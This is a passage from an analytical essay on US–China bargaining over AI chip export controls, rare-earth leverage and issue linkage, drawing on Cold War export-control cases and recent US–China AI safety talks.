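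The security complaint had some basis in American politics, whether or not it was true of the H20. Members of Congress were proposing to require chip companies to build location checks into their products. These checks would help Washington enforce its rules, but they would also give Beijing another reason to avoid the chips. Farrell and Newman's two kinds of power can therefore work against each other, because a buyer that expects surveillance has a reason to leave before the supplier can threaten to cut it off.

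Beijing continued to hold back on the far more powerful H200. By May 2026 Washington had licensed about ten Chinese buyers, but Nvidia had delivered nothing. Each purchase also needed approval from China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

Deliveries began in the summer. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of the H200 to China. Nvidia put them at less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue for the quarter ending 26 July. In August, Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about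 10,000. By early November several large internet companies had that many.

Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the following quarter would pay for about 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. That sales total covers the whole Hopper generation, and Nvidia has not said whether it includes chips that only reached Hong Kong. Licensed sales have therefore probably brought tens of thousands of chips to the mainland. The *Financial Times* report puts the American limit at 100,000 chips per company, while *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) puts it at 75,000. Even at the lower limit, ten buyers could have ordered 750,000 chips, so China has probably admitted about a tenth of what Washington allowed, or less.

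About 600,000 more H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Nvidia had probably not yet sold most of them, because at $30,000 each they would be worth $18 billion, far more than its reported sales. Together they could perform 1.2 zetta-operations per second, more than the 1 zetta-operation per second assumed earlier for all the AI chips in mainland China. Any that Chinese companies have already bought are a reserve against an American cut-off.

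Nvidia then stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) describes the managers who had just replaced Huang as much more cautious about China. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that Nvidia reinstated Huang later in November, but the company has not announced that shipments will resume. The halt gave Washington no leverage because nobody told Beijing what it could do to get shipments resumed.

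### What Beijing will let its companies depend on

Beijing is rationing American chips according to use. In July 2026, The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy a limited number of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. For inference, officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors. This policy makes sense for a government that wants to keep up in AI without depending on American chips, because Chinese chips are a better substitute in inference than in training.

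Chinese companies want more H200 chips. AsiaOne reports that an eight-chip H200 server was selling for more than 6 million yuan in mainland China at the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. That is roughly $900,000, or more than $110,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. The US government had already licensed the H200, so China's import policy caused much of this shortage. Chinese leaders were making their companies pay heavily so that the country would depend less on an American supplier.

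Huang's warning about a protected market for Huawei therefore looks weaker than it did in 2025, because Beijing protects Huawei even when Washington permits sales. Huang could reply that the American bans convinced Beijing to protect Huawei. That may be true, but lifting a ban later does not change Beijing's mind. Hirschman qualified his own theory in a similar way in a 1978 essay, arguing that a dependent country often works harder to escape its dependence than the dominant country does to maintain it.

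However, AsiaOne reports that by October 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with American export rules. At list price, the cards cost more than $35 billion, about 15 times Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the latest quarter. If the companies receive and install them, China will depend on American hardware much more than the H200 figures suggest, and Washington could then threaten to restrict the next order.

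Beijing might also be refusing chips as a bargaining tactic. Before the Busan summit, Washington was considering sales of the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip. Saif Khan, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, told Domino Theory that Xi might present allowing B30A imports as a favour to Trump even though he wanted the chip. Hiding its interest could let Beijing concede less in return. But keeping up a pretence for more than a year while Chinese companies ran short of computing power would have been damaging, so a real desire for self-reliance explains Beijing's conduct better.

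### Rare earths as counter-leverage

China's rare-earth controls have been better suited to bargaining than US chip controls, partly because they hurt quickly. Beijing imposed its licensing requirement in April 2025, and in May Ford closed a Chicago assembly plant for a week because it lacked magnets. Beijing could also relieve the shortage by issuing licences and recreate it by withholding them, whereas Washington cannot take back chips once they have been sold.

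The most certain gains from China's pressure were the end of the ban on design software and the suspension of the subsidiaries rule. Access to the H20 chip may have been another. Some specialists in the ChinaFile exchange saw wider effects. One argued that the possibility of another magnet shortage was discouraging the Trump administration from imposing major new chip controls. Another said that the magnet cut-off had wrongly convinced Washington that China held "all the cards", and that a series of American concessions had followed.

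That contributor's list included Taiwan. The administration had effectively refused to let the island's president travel through New York, stopped a visit by its defence minister and held back a $400 million arms package. These steps bear more directly on deterrence than most chip licences do, and rare earths may have been the reason for them. But the same contributor said Beijing was also extracting concessions by using the prospect of a presidential visit, which Trump wanted. The evidence does not show how much rare earths and the visit each contributed to the decisions on Taiwan.

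China's threat to cause a shortage gave it only limited leverage. It helped China resist new controls more than remove old ones. The threat led Washington to remove restrictions that were only weeks old and may have delayed others, but the October 2022 controls remain in force, and Washington has since added its rule on remote access. Beijing threatened countermeasures over that rule, then extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony.

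Beijing also has trouble giving credible assurances. American officials complained after both Geneva and Busan that rare-earth deliveries fell short. If Washington concludes that shortages will continue whatever it offers, it has less reason to make concessions. China has also kept its ban on exports of some metals to American military users while suspending its wider ban. This resembles Washington's treatment of Blackwell chips. Both governments offer relief to civilian industry as part of a bargain but keep the restrictions they value for their direct effect on the other's strength.

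### How soon each side can replace what it lacks

For the United States, processing rare earths is a bigger problem than obtaining the ore. The International Energy Agency estimated that in 2024 China refined about 91 percent of the rare earths used in magnets and made 94 percent of the strongest permanent magnets. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest in the American producer MP Materials and support its prices. The company planned to start commissioning a large new magnet factory in 2028. Replacing Chinese supplies of heavy rare earths, which help magnets withstand high temperatures, may take longer because few plants outside China can separate them.

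China can already make some AI chips, but Huawei does not plan to match the H200 until late 2027, and making millions of chips is harder than matching one. China therefore faces several years of dependence, as does the United States. In a short confrontation, China's threat would take effect faster, because American factories can run out of magnets within months, while Chinese laboratories can keep using old chips and make up part of the shortfall with rented computing power and better software.

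A longer dispute may favour Washington. The most important military needs use a small part of the total magnet supply, so modest production outside China could cover them. Chinese laboratories need more computing power every year to keep pace with American ones, so a domestic supply that would be ample today could be inadequate by 2029. This depends on computing power remaining important, and better algorithms could reduce China's disadvantage.

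### Whether using a threat wears it out

Carrying out a threat can make the next one more believable. After the shortages of spring 2025, Washington could not easily dismiss China's October controls as a bluff. But carrying out a threat also gives the target a reason to find other suppliers. Suppose a shortage would cost a country 10 units a month. If replacing the supplier would take ten years, the supplier can threaten a total loss of 1,200. If a real shortage persuades the country to start an emergency programme that takes three years, the most it can lose falls to 360 when the programme starts, and to 120 when one year remains.

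Japan's experience suggests that countries are slow to reduce their dependence on a dominant supplier. In 2010, during a dispute over a detained Chinese trawler captain, Japanese companies reported that rare-earth shipments from China had stopped. The Japanese government then financed mines and processing abroad, recycling, and research into magnets that needed less of the metals. Over the next decade, China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from roughly 90 percent to about 60 percent, which left Japan less vulnerable but still reliant on China for most of its supply.

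China's response to chip controls looks similar. In his explanation of the country's new five-year plan, published in October 2025, Xi made self-sufficiency in technology the most important task. China had pursued that goal long before the American controls of 2022, but the controls gave Chinese companies that preferred Nvidia a commercial reason to help, since Washington might cut off their supply at any time. Reuters reported that by November 2025 Beijing had told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips.

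Threats can also lose force when a government keeps postponing them. One ChinaFile contributor thought Washington's repeated 90-day tariff pauses were losing their credibility as leverage. The subsidiaries rule could have the same problem, since its return seems less likely each time the government extends its suspension.

### Whether chips are still worth bargaining over

The Chatham House commentary *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Washington is wrong to treat advanced chips as a permanent chokepoint. It points to smuggling and better algorithms, such as DeepSeek's more efficient use of memory. It also argues that a country's success increasingly depends on how widely its people and businesses use AI, and that such use often requires only small models.

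The commentary recommends keeping export controls and adding other restrictions. Governments could limit the computing power available for training, control who may query advanced models and on what scale, and check the identity of customers who use them through the cloud. A rival would find it harder to get round all of these at once. Chatham House adds that sudden changes in American policy make planning difficult for Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies Washington needs for its controls to work. Trading away a control would be another sudden change for them to plan around.

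Most of this argument concerns the direct effect. If China can build strong models with fewer chips, the controls hold it back less and relief is worth less to Beijing, so *C* in the formula above falls. But it does not fall to zero just because hardware is one bottleneck among several. In October, sellers in China were asking more than 20 million yuan for a server with Blackwell chips, which Washington still bars from China. Chinese buyers would be unlikely to pay that much if algorithms had made the best chips unnecessary.

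Beijing also still asks for relief. One ChinaFile contributor had "no doubt" in September 2025 that it was pressing Washington hard to loosen technology controls further, and in November 2026 its Commerce Ministry asked for consultations over the remote-access rule. These requests are good evidence that the controls still matter to China, but weaker evidence of leverage, because Beijing can ask for relief without giving anything up. Its willingness to make concessions is a better measure, and it has publicly offered none for the H200.

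Beijing has been more willing to make concessions for relief that helps China make its own chips. In London and Busan, it eased rare-earth controls and regained access to design software, parts and equipment. Two bargains are a small sample, and both concerned restrictions that Washington had just imposed. Still, they fit Khan's view that China needs the United States to loosen controls on chipmaking tools as well as chips. Washington may therefore win the largest concessions by offering equipment, but it could not take the equipment back, and China would need American chips less in later negotiations.

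## Tying AI to tariffs, minerals and other trade issues

Linkage means making agreement on one issue depend on agreement on another. Governments do this because a deal on a single issue often leaves one side worse off, so that side has no reason to sign. In London in June 2025, for example, the United States restored access to chip-design software and China released rare earths.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that easing a chip control would be worth 7 to China, while the United States would lose 4 in security. Reliable deliveries of rare earths would be worth 6 to the United States, while China would lose 2 in leverage. The two governments could also cut some tariffs, which would be worth 1 to each.

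| Deal | United States | China | Do both sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip relief alone | −4 | +7 | No, the United States would lose |
| Rare earths alone | +6 | −2 | No, China would lose |
| Chip relief and rare earths | +2 | +5 | Yes |
| Tariff cut alone | +1 | +1 | Yes |
| Tariff cut and chip relief | −3 | +8 | No, the United States would lose |

Chip relief and rare earths fail as separate deals but succeed as a package, because each government values what it receives more than what it gives up. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, used the economics of exchange to argue that such packages let states reach more mutually beneficial deals. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, pointed out that adding an issue can also destroy an agreement. In the table, the tariff cut would succeed by itself but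 fails if China also insists on chip relief. Larger packages also take more work to negotiate, which both earlier works emphasised, according to Carraro and Marchiori (2004) in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*.

Tollison and Willett contrasted these packages with linkage in which a country uses a dominant position on one issue to win advantages on others. Suppose China cuts off the United States' normal supply of rare earths to have something to trade, leaving the United States 6 worse off. The package restores the 6 but reduces U.S. security by 4, so the United States ends up 4 worse off than before the cut-off. It still signs, because refusing would leave it 6 worse off. Whether a chips-for-minerals deal benefits both countries therefore depends on whether it is compared with conditions before or after such moves, and in 2025 each government had created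 much of what it later traded.

The table also treats each country as a single decision-maker. In *Entangling Alliances*, Musgrave (2010) argues that presidents link issues for their own advantage, which may differ from the nation's. Richard Nixon wanted Japan to limit its textile exports, against the advice of his economic advisers and the State Department. He got those limits by linking textiles to the return of Okinawa, which American forces had occupied since 1945. Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea posed a similar threat to American textile makers, but Nixon refused to link trade and security with them.

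In Musgrave's model, Congress can veto the president's package, so Congress never ends up worse off than under the status quo. It has no such veto over chip licences, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can issue under existing law. So a president can trade away security that Congress values in return for something that helps him more.

### The argument for including AI

The argument for including AI in economic deals depends on four premises: China highly values relief from a US control, the United States values something else more than keeping that control, the loss of security has a limit, and both sides will honor the deal.

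Chinese companies pay high prices for Nvidia servers, which shows that China wants relief from export controls. But Beijing held back most H200 imports, so it may concede less for finished chips than Americans expect. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, warned that in deals with other countries, too, Washington can overestimate the value of its offer and end up with no deal if the foreign government does not share Silicon Valley's view of AI's importance.

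It is harder to say what the United States should want in return. Magnets are the best candidate, since American industry cannot quickly replace Chinese supplies, and soybean purchases are a worse one. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy say trading cutting-edge chips for soybean sales is unlikely to be the best use of American leverage, though it might help a politically important group of voters.

Some supporters of chip sales deny that the United States gives up anything by selling. Phil Kerpen, president of the advocacy group American Commitment, wrote in The Washington Times in May 2026 that export controls work like sanctions on America's own companies, which need large foreign markets to pay for research. If he is right, the United States would lose nothing by selling chips in exchange for a Chinese concession. But a government that held this view would want to sell regardless of what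 China offered, so Beijing would have no reason to offer anything. Kerpen also argues that controls cannot stop technology from spreading because a rival needs only one smuggled chip to copy. But a copied design is of little use to a country whose factories cannot make enough advanced chips.

The loss is easiest to limit when the deal specifies a chip and a quantity. A president could decide, for instance, that the deal is worth advancing Chinese AI by a few months. But that calculation fails if officials do not know what the goods can do. *Details Of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), describes an example from a 1970 sale to the Soviet Union. The Commerce Department licensed five systems that searched for oil by analysing seismic signals. Their processors could also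 help find submarines. Published reports had discussed such military uses since 1968, but no official reviewing the licences raised them.

In the other seven cases that GAO studied, officials did recognise the military risk. That risk is harder to judge for AI chips because their uses depend on models that do not yet exist. A limit on quantity would cap how much computing power China received, but better software could later do more with that power.

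The fourth premise runs into the commitment problem. A deal can restore the restrictions if the buyer breaks its promise, but this does little once the buyer has learned what it wanted. In 1978, Washington licensed an American company to send the Soviet Union technical data on protective coatings for engine parts. It revoked the licences in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. By then, according to GAO, the company had transferred all the data and provided part of the training.

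These objections are stronger against some deals than others. The case for including AI in trade talks is strongest when Washington would trade relief it can withdraw, such as licences for rented computing power, for minerals that US weapons makers need. It is weakest when Washington would trade chipmaking know-how for farm purchases.

### The argument for keeping AI out

Opponents of these deals say that security goods have no fair price. A negotiator can count jets and tons of soybeans, but cannot measure how better Chinese models would affect a war that may never happen. Negotiators are therefore likely to favour the gains they can count, especially before a summit. Yet governments compare security with money whenever they set a defence budget, and refusing to trade can also harm security. If a missile factory runs out of magnets because Washington would not relax a chip control, the control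 has done some harm to US security. The lack of a market price is a good reason to keep chips out of deals over soybeans, but a weaker reason to keep them out of deals over military supplies.

Another argument is that one concession invites demands for the next. Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* says that Washington traditionally refused to discuss trading export controls for commercial benefits. Now that it has discussed such trades, the article predicts that Chinese negotiators will press for more. It also cites reports that the Trump administration froze new controls before the 2025 Stockholm talks so as not to disrupt them. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a similar pause after the Busan summit.

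Beijing loses nothing by making requests, however, and Washington can refuse them. Washington has still not allowed Blackwell chips to be sold to China, and the remote-access rule of November 2026 ended the pause that CSIS described. The precedent has made it harder to refuse, though some controls are still not negotiable.

Just Security recommends separating "foundational" controls, which protect long-term security and are not negotiable, from "transactional" ones, which officials adopt to trade away. China would then know which controls it could bargain over. But Washington has changed its position on which chips it will sell, so Beijing would have reason to doubt that the foundational controls would stay in place. Transactional controls also have lasting drawbacks. CSIS reports that Beijing moved funding to Chinese software companies after the short ban on chip-design software in 2025,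 and that it continued the effort with the same urgency after Washington lifted the ban.

The most serious warning is that allied governments have less reason to accept losses from American restrictions if Washington may later trade those restrictions for soybean orders. Dutch, Japanese and South Korean companies lose sales when they comply. CSIS says allies fear being left "holding the bag", and Just Security adds that many already suspected Washington of using security as a cover for commercial competition.

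But allied governments have their own reasons to keep advanced equipment from the Chinese military, and Washington can pressure them. CSIS notes that BIS claimed authority over Dutch chipmaking machines until the Netherlands adopted comparable controls. Neither CSIS nor Just Security names an ally that has dropped a control because of the 2025 bargains, so the danger that allies will do so is plausible but still mostly a prediction.

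### What American law allows

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government restrict exports to keep other countries from gaining military strength that would harm American security, or where necessary "to further significantly the foreign policy of the United States" or to meet its international obligations. The government is supposed to consider the effect on the American economy first and to restrict exports only as far as necessary.

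These purposes limit the reasons for imposing a control more than the reasons for lifting one. Trading away a chip restriction may be unwise, but the Act does not require the president to keep it. A restriction created only to be traded is harder to justify under the Act. In 2025 Washington restricted exports of ethane, a gas used to make plastics. CSIS and Just Security both consider that restriction unrelated to security. Officials could argue that gaining leverage over China furthers foreign policy. Few courts would examine that argument, because the Act exempts most licensing decisions from the usual judicial review.

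Lawyers objected to Nvidia's revenue share under both the Act's ban on licence fees and the Constitution's ban on export taxes. The government could argue that the share was a condition of approval and not a fee for considering the request, but this would leave the ban on fees with little meaning. On export taxes, the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge in 1998 because it rose with the value of the cargo instead of the port services that exporters used. A share of chip revenue also rises with the value of the goods. The companies best placed to sue may be reluctant to do so because they want the licences.

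Just Security proposes that Congress allow published fees to pay for faster licensing. It also suggests offering China relief on old items already widely available, including some machine tools. Such relief would be safe, but China would give little in return for permission to buy what it can get elsewhere.

### ZTE and the claim that controls were never for sale

According to CSIS, export controls "were never treated as bargaining chips" in the past, and Washington adjusted them only when an adversary's behaviour, the technology or the threat changed. CSIS says this began to shift under the Biden administration.

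The case of ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, is an exception to that history. In 2017 ZTE admitted illegally sending American technology to Iran and agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion. In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that the company had lied about disciplining the employees involved, and barred American suppliers from dealing with it for seven years. Because ZTE depended on American chips, it stopped its main operations within weeks.

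On 13 May, Trump wrote that he and Xi were working to get ZTE back into business. The next day he said this reflected "the larger trade deal we are negotiating with China". In June the Commerce Department agreed to lift the ban if ZTE paid a $1 billion penalty, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its leadership and accepted outside compliance monitors. The ban ended in July. The Senate had voted for a provision to restore the ban, but Congress dropped it from the final bill.

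Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross described the settlement as law enforcement, separate from trade. The ban did punish one company for breaking the rules, whereas the chip controls of October 2022 withhold a technology from a whole country. But Trump himself said, more than four years before those controls, that ZTE was part of the trade negotiations. That doesn't show he gained anything from China. Beijing announced no concession in return, and the first large American tariffs on Chinese goods took effect a week before the ban ended.

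### CoCom and Kissinger's linkage

Washington was already using export licences to seek concessions during the Cold War. The United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to Communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began work in January 1950. *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), describes CoCom in its chapter *Multilateral Export Control Policy* as a gentlemen's agreement without a treaty or any power of enforcement. Members kept common lists of restricted goods, and a company could sell a listed item only if every member approved an exception.

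CoCom members approved nearly all requests for exceptions to their export controls. In 1977 they refused only 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States objected in 30 of those cases. Yet American companies made about half of all requests, largely because they led the world in computers. CoCom survived these exceptions, which is evidence that allies will sometimes keep a rule that costs them sales. But allies could vote on each CoCom exception, and they have no vote on a bargain between Washington and Beijing.

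Members also noticed unequal treatment. In 1978 Washington asked to send a laser with welding equipment to a Soviet car factory. GAO reports that another member objected because Washington had recently opposed that member's request to supply the same kind of equipment to the same factory.

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser and later secretary of state, pursued a broad form of linkage. Better Soviet behaviour on Vietnam or arms control would bring more trade, and trade would give Moscow a reason to keep behaving well. He hoped for interdependence that "adds an element of stability to the political relationship" (quoted in *The Farewell Dossier*, 2008).

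A sale of 311 gear-cutting machines for Soviet vehicle plants shows how this worked. American law restricted the machines, although CoCom did not, and Nixon refused the licences three times from 1969. According to GAO's account of the files, officials considered what to seek from Moscow in return. The State Department suggested approving the sale and then quietly asking Moscow to help improve conditions for American prisoners in North Vietnam. The deputy defence secretary wanted to approve the sale but review the case after a few months, depending on progress in the Vietnam peace talks and on the prisoners. The defence secretary wanted a specific concession before approval.

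Soviet leaders knew about the attempt and publicly rejected it. Nixon approved the sale in May 1971, and the files record neither his reasons nor any Soviet concession. This case contradicts CSIS's "never". Officials also tried to trade the licences only after concluding that other countries could supply comparable machines, a safeguard that recent chip deals have lacked.

West German governments before 1969 had no more success. They tried both withholding trade and offering it to win Soviet concessions on German reunification, but gained only marginal compromises, according to *The East-West Trade Policies of America's CoCom Allies*, another chapter of the OTA study.

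### The Bryant grinders

The best-known dispute over a Cold War sale concerns the Bryant Chucking Grinder Company of Vermont, whose machines ground the tiny precision ball bearings used in guidance instruments. The Commerce Department revoked licences for similar machines in 1961. In 1972 a committee of the reviewing agencies unanimously advised against a new sale. The White House received this advice just before Nixon travelled to Moscow.

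After he returned, officials reopened the case, arguing that the Soviet Union could buy comparable machines elsewhere. GAO describes a matching sale without naming the company. By its account, a Commerce Department technician visited a Swiss factory, watched American and Swiss grinders work side by side, and judged them comparable. The Defense Department withdrew its objection without asking whether Switzerland could be persuaded not to sell, and the Commerce Department issued the licences four months after the committee had advised against them.

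Critics later blamed the grinders for making Soviet missiles more accurate. *Exporting U.S. Technology*, a column on the website of the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly, says that the Soviet Union imported 164 of them and calls the bearings they make essential to missile guidance. GAO partly supports this charge, finding that the officials who approved the sale knew the grinders could, and probably would, ease a shortage of precision bearings in the Soviet military.

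The grinders did not necessarily make the missiles more accurate. The Soviet Union began flight-testing its new multiple-warhead missiles at about the time of the sale, so engineers had designed the original guidance systems without bearings from these machines. The grinders could still have helped factories mass-produce those systems or improve later versions. If Swiss machines really were as good, refusing the sale would have achieved little unless Switzerland had also refused. Switzerland was outside CoCom but cooperated informally, so it might have agreed to refuse, and officials could have reduced the risk of the sale by asking.

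The timing suggests that Nixon approved exporting the grinders to improve relations after the summit. GAO reports no specific Soviet concession in return, but it says the decision broke Nixon's own policy that exports contributing significantly to Soviet military hardware could not be justified by the availability of foreign substitutes.

### The computer for TASS

In July 1978, after Soviet courts sentenced several dissidents, Jimmy Carter punished Moscow by cancelling the sale of a $6.8 million Sperry Univac computer to TASS, the Soviet state news agency. TASS wanted the computer for the 1980 Moscow Olympics. According to JTA's *Carter Takes Economic Action Against the Soviet Union*, Carter was still expected to allow a $144 million deal for a plant to make oil-drilling bits.

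Carter's advisers disagreed about what the refusal could achieve. Time's *Is trade a good weapon?* reports that national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski and his allies thought the United States could use the Soviet need for American technology to win political concessions. The commerce secretary, Juanita Kreps, expected American companies to lose business while Soviet policy stayed the same. One senior official asked whether Moscow would free dissidents over a computer "that they could buy from the French".

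Carter reversed his decision in April 1979, but the TASS contract went to a French company. That month, Moscow released one of the dissidents, Alexander Ginzburg, with four others in exchange for two convicted Soviet spies. The exchange explains his release better than the computer does, since TASS had another supplier.

Carter's refusal also annoyed the allies. West German officials told OTA that the decision and its reversal had bewildered them and had not helped CoCom. French officials criticised the refusal even though a French company had profited from it. They disliked American restrictions that changed for political reasons. CSIS and Just Security expect allies to make the same complaint today.

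Before Carter's decision on the sale, a computer-industry source quoted in *Sperry Univac Computers Might Carry News of Moscow Olympics* said officials feared that such message-switching systems could serve military communications. If that fear had been decisive, Carter would have had little reason to change his mind nine months later. By contrast, the administration refused on security grounds to sell the Soviet Union a more powerful computer, the Cyber 76. The Soviets wanted it for weather research, but the Pentagon and the National Security Agency relied on an earlier model. Time called the refusal sound, and it did not need a Soviet concession to succeed.

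### How far these cases apply to AI chips

In the grinder and TASS cases, the Soviet Union could turn to Swiss or French sellers. China has fewer alternatives, because American companies and their allied suppliers dominate the market for AI chips. China would therefore lose more from an American refusal than TASS lost from Carter's. China's most important alternative is Huawei, which Washington cannot ask to stop selling. If Huawei catches up with the H200 and can make enough chips, the argument that persuaded officials to license the grinders will apply more strongly to the H200.

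China also has more to offer and to withhold than the Soviet Union did. American trade with all Communist countries came to $6.3 billion in 1978, about 4 percent of American foreign trade, and OTA considered it a minor part of the economy. No Cold War president had to deal with car factories closing because Moscow had stopped a shipment. The failure of linkage in the 1970s is therefore weak evidence that China would refuse to make concessions in return for relief, and the bargains in London and Busan show that it sometimes will make them. The Cold War record is even weaker evidence of how well a president resists pressure when the rival can retaliate against American industry.

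The Cold War difficulty of controlling knowledge applies more closely to AI. *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a study of Soviet technology, reports the criticism that the controls of the 1970s focused too much on products and too little on skills and know-how. Chip controls have a similar gap, since Chinese laboratories can learn from American models and published methods without importing chips.

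Equipment can leak too, as it did to Poland in the 1970s. In 1972 Nixon dropped American objections to an allied sale of chipmaking technology to Poland, officially for televisions, calculators and small computers. American visitors later saw American chipmaking equipment in use there, and a senior Polish official admitted Poland had acquired some of its equipment illegally. Polish officials said they could get any equipment they really wanted, but would rather buy it directly from American companies than secondhand at perhaps twice the price. Buyers of smuggled Nvidia chips face a similar choice, which supports the claim that licensed sales draw some trade away from smugglers but doesn't show that the licensed goods would stay in civilian hands.

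American officials tried to solve that problem in 1975, when they licensed a large computer for the Soviet Union's Kama River truck plant. A task force wanted the American supplier to keep staff on site for four or five years and report how the plant used the machine. The supplier refused to let its employees collect the data, because Soviet authorities might accuse them of spying. Officials agreed instead that a plant representative would send the American embassy monthly reports countersigned by the supplier. When GAO later asked for the licence to see which safeguards it contained, the Commerce Department could not find it.

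## Whether safety agreements should be paid for with chips

When China promises to buy American soybeans, it does the United States a favour and can reasonably ask for one in return. Precautions against dangerous AI aren't always favours of this kind. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. According to Anthropic, the makers of Firefox used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anyone in China who updates Firefox gets those fixes too, although no Chinese institution had access to the model.

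Other precautions slow down whoever adopts them. Suppose American laboratories had to test every new model for three months before releasing it. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, so the gap between released models would shrink to about four. The gap would grow to about ten months if only China accepted the delay, and stay at about seven if both countries did.

The table illustrates this difference with invented numbers. Each precaution prevents damage worth 4 to the country that takes it and 3 to its rival, since a cyberattack or an epidemic can cross borders. It also weakens the country's position in the AI race and strengthens its rival's by the same amount.

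| Precaution | Position lost to the rival | Result for a country that acts alone | Result if only its rival acts | Result for each if both act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better tests for dangerous abilities | 1 | +3 | +4 | +7 |
| Three-month delay before every release | 10 | −6 | +13 | +7 |

Each country should adopt the better tests whatever the other does, so neither needs to be offered chips in return. The delay is harder to secure. Both countries would gain 7 by accepting it together, but each would do better if only the other accepted it. Each therefore needs assurance that the other will keep its word, but neither needs chips, because each gets the other's delay in return for its own.

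Payment makes more sense when only one side gives something up. Most of the best downloadable models are Chinese, so a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models would mainly restrict China. If China lost 6 units of value from the ban and the United States gained 13, any payment worth between 6 and 13 units would leave both better off.

Chips are an awkward way to pay, though. By the earlier estimates, a million H200s would advance Chinese AI by six weeks to seven months, which could cancel the benefit of a three-month delay. China could also start publishing weights again once the chips arrived.

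### Talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), Washington sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. McGuire, who worked for the administration that sent the American team, writes that the Americans described the greatest shared risks and the Chinese diplomats complained about controls on AI chips. Beijing's own readout confirms that its delegation objected to American restrictions. The White House reported that the Americans raised a grievance of their own, China's misuse of AI.

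In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander stress that this was not a formal agreement and that neither country's restraint depended on the other's. The diplomats negotiated when and how to announce the policy, but each government had its own reasons for following it. The United States did not trade chip access for the statement, and a few weeks later it tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory.

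Official contact on AI resumed after the Beijing summit of May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models from "nonstate actors", such as terrorists and criminals. Domino Theory reports that China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the planned dialogue on 19 May but gave no details. Stan noted that nobody had signed anything by mid-September.

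The dialogue first met later that month as part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to a Commerce Ministry spokesman cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry said Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the AI talks, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). The same two officials negotiate tariffs and the trade truce. Most American specialists want to keep AI safety separate from bargaining over chips, but the two governments have assigned both subjects to the same people.

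Xi's visit to Washington a few days later produced two commitments on AI: a dialogue on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text calls it AI.

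It is unclear whether the second round took place. On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting describe what the presidents said about AI, but not a separate expert session.

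Bessent announced one result from Shenzhen, telling CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (quoted in Faisal's *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026)). In Xinhua's more general English-language account, Xi calls for AI to remain under human control and does not mention the armed forces.

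In May, McGuire predicted that nuclear weapons would probably be the only military use of AI that the two countries agreed to restrict. If Bessent's account is right, they have now gone further in principle. But as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side has explained how the understanding will work. An officer who spends two seconds approving a list of targets that a program has chosen is "involved" in the decision. Until the governments define that word and "major", the understanding need not restrict either military, so McGuire's prediction may still hold in practice.

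### What the incident channel requires

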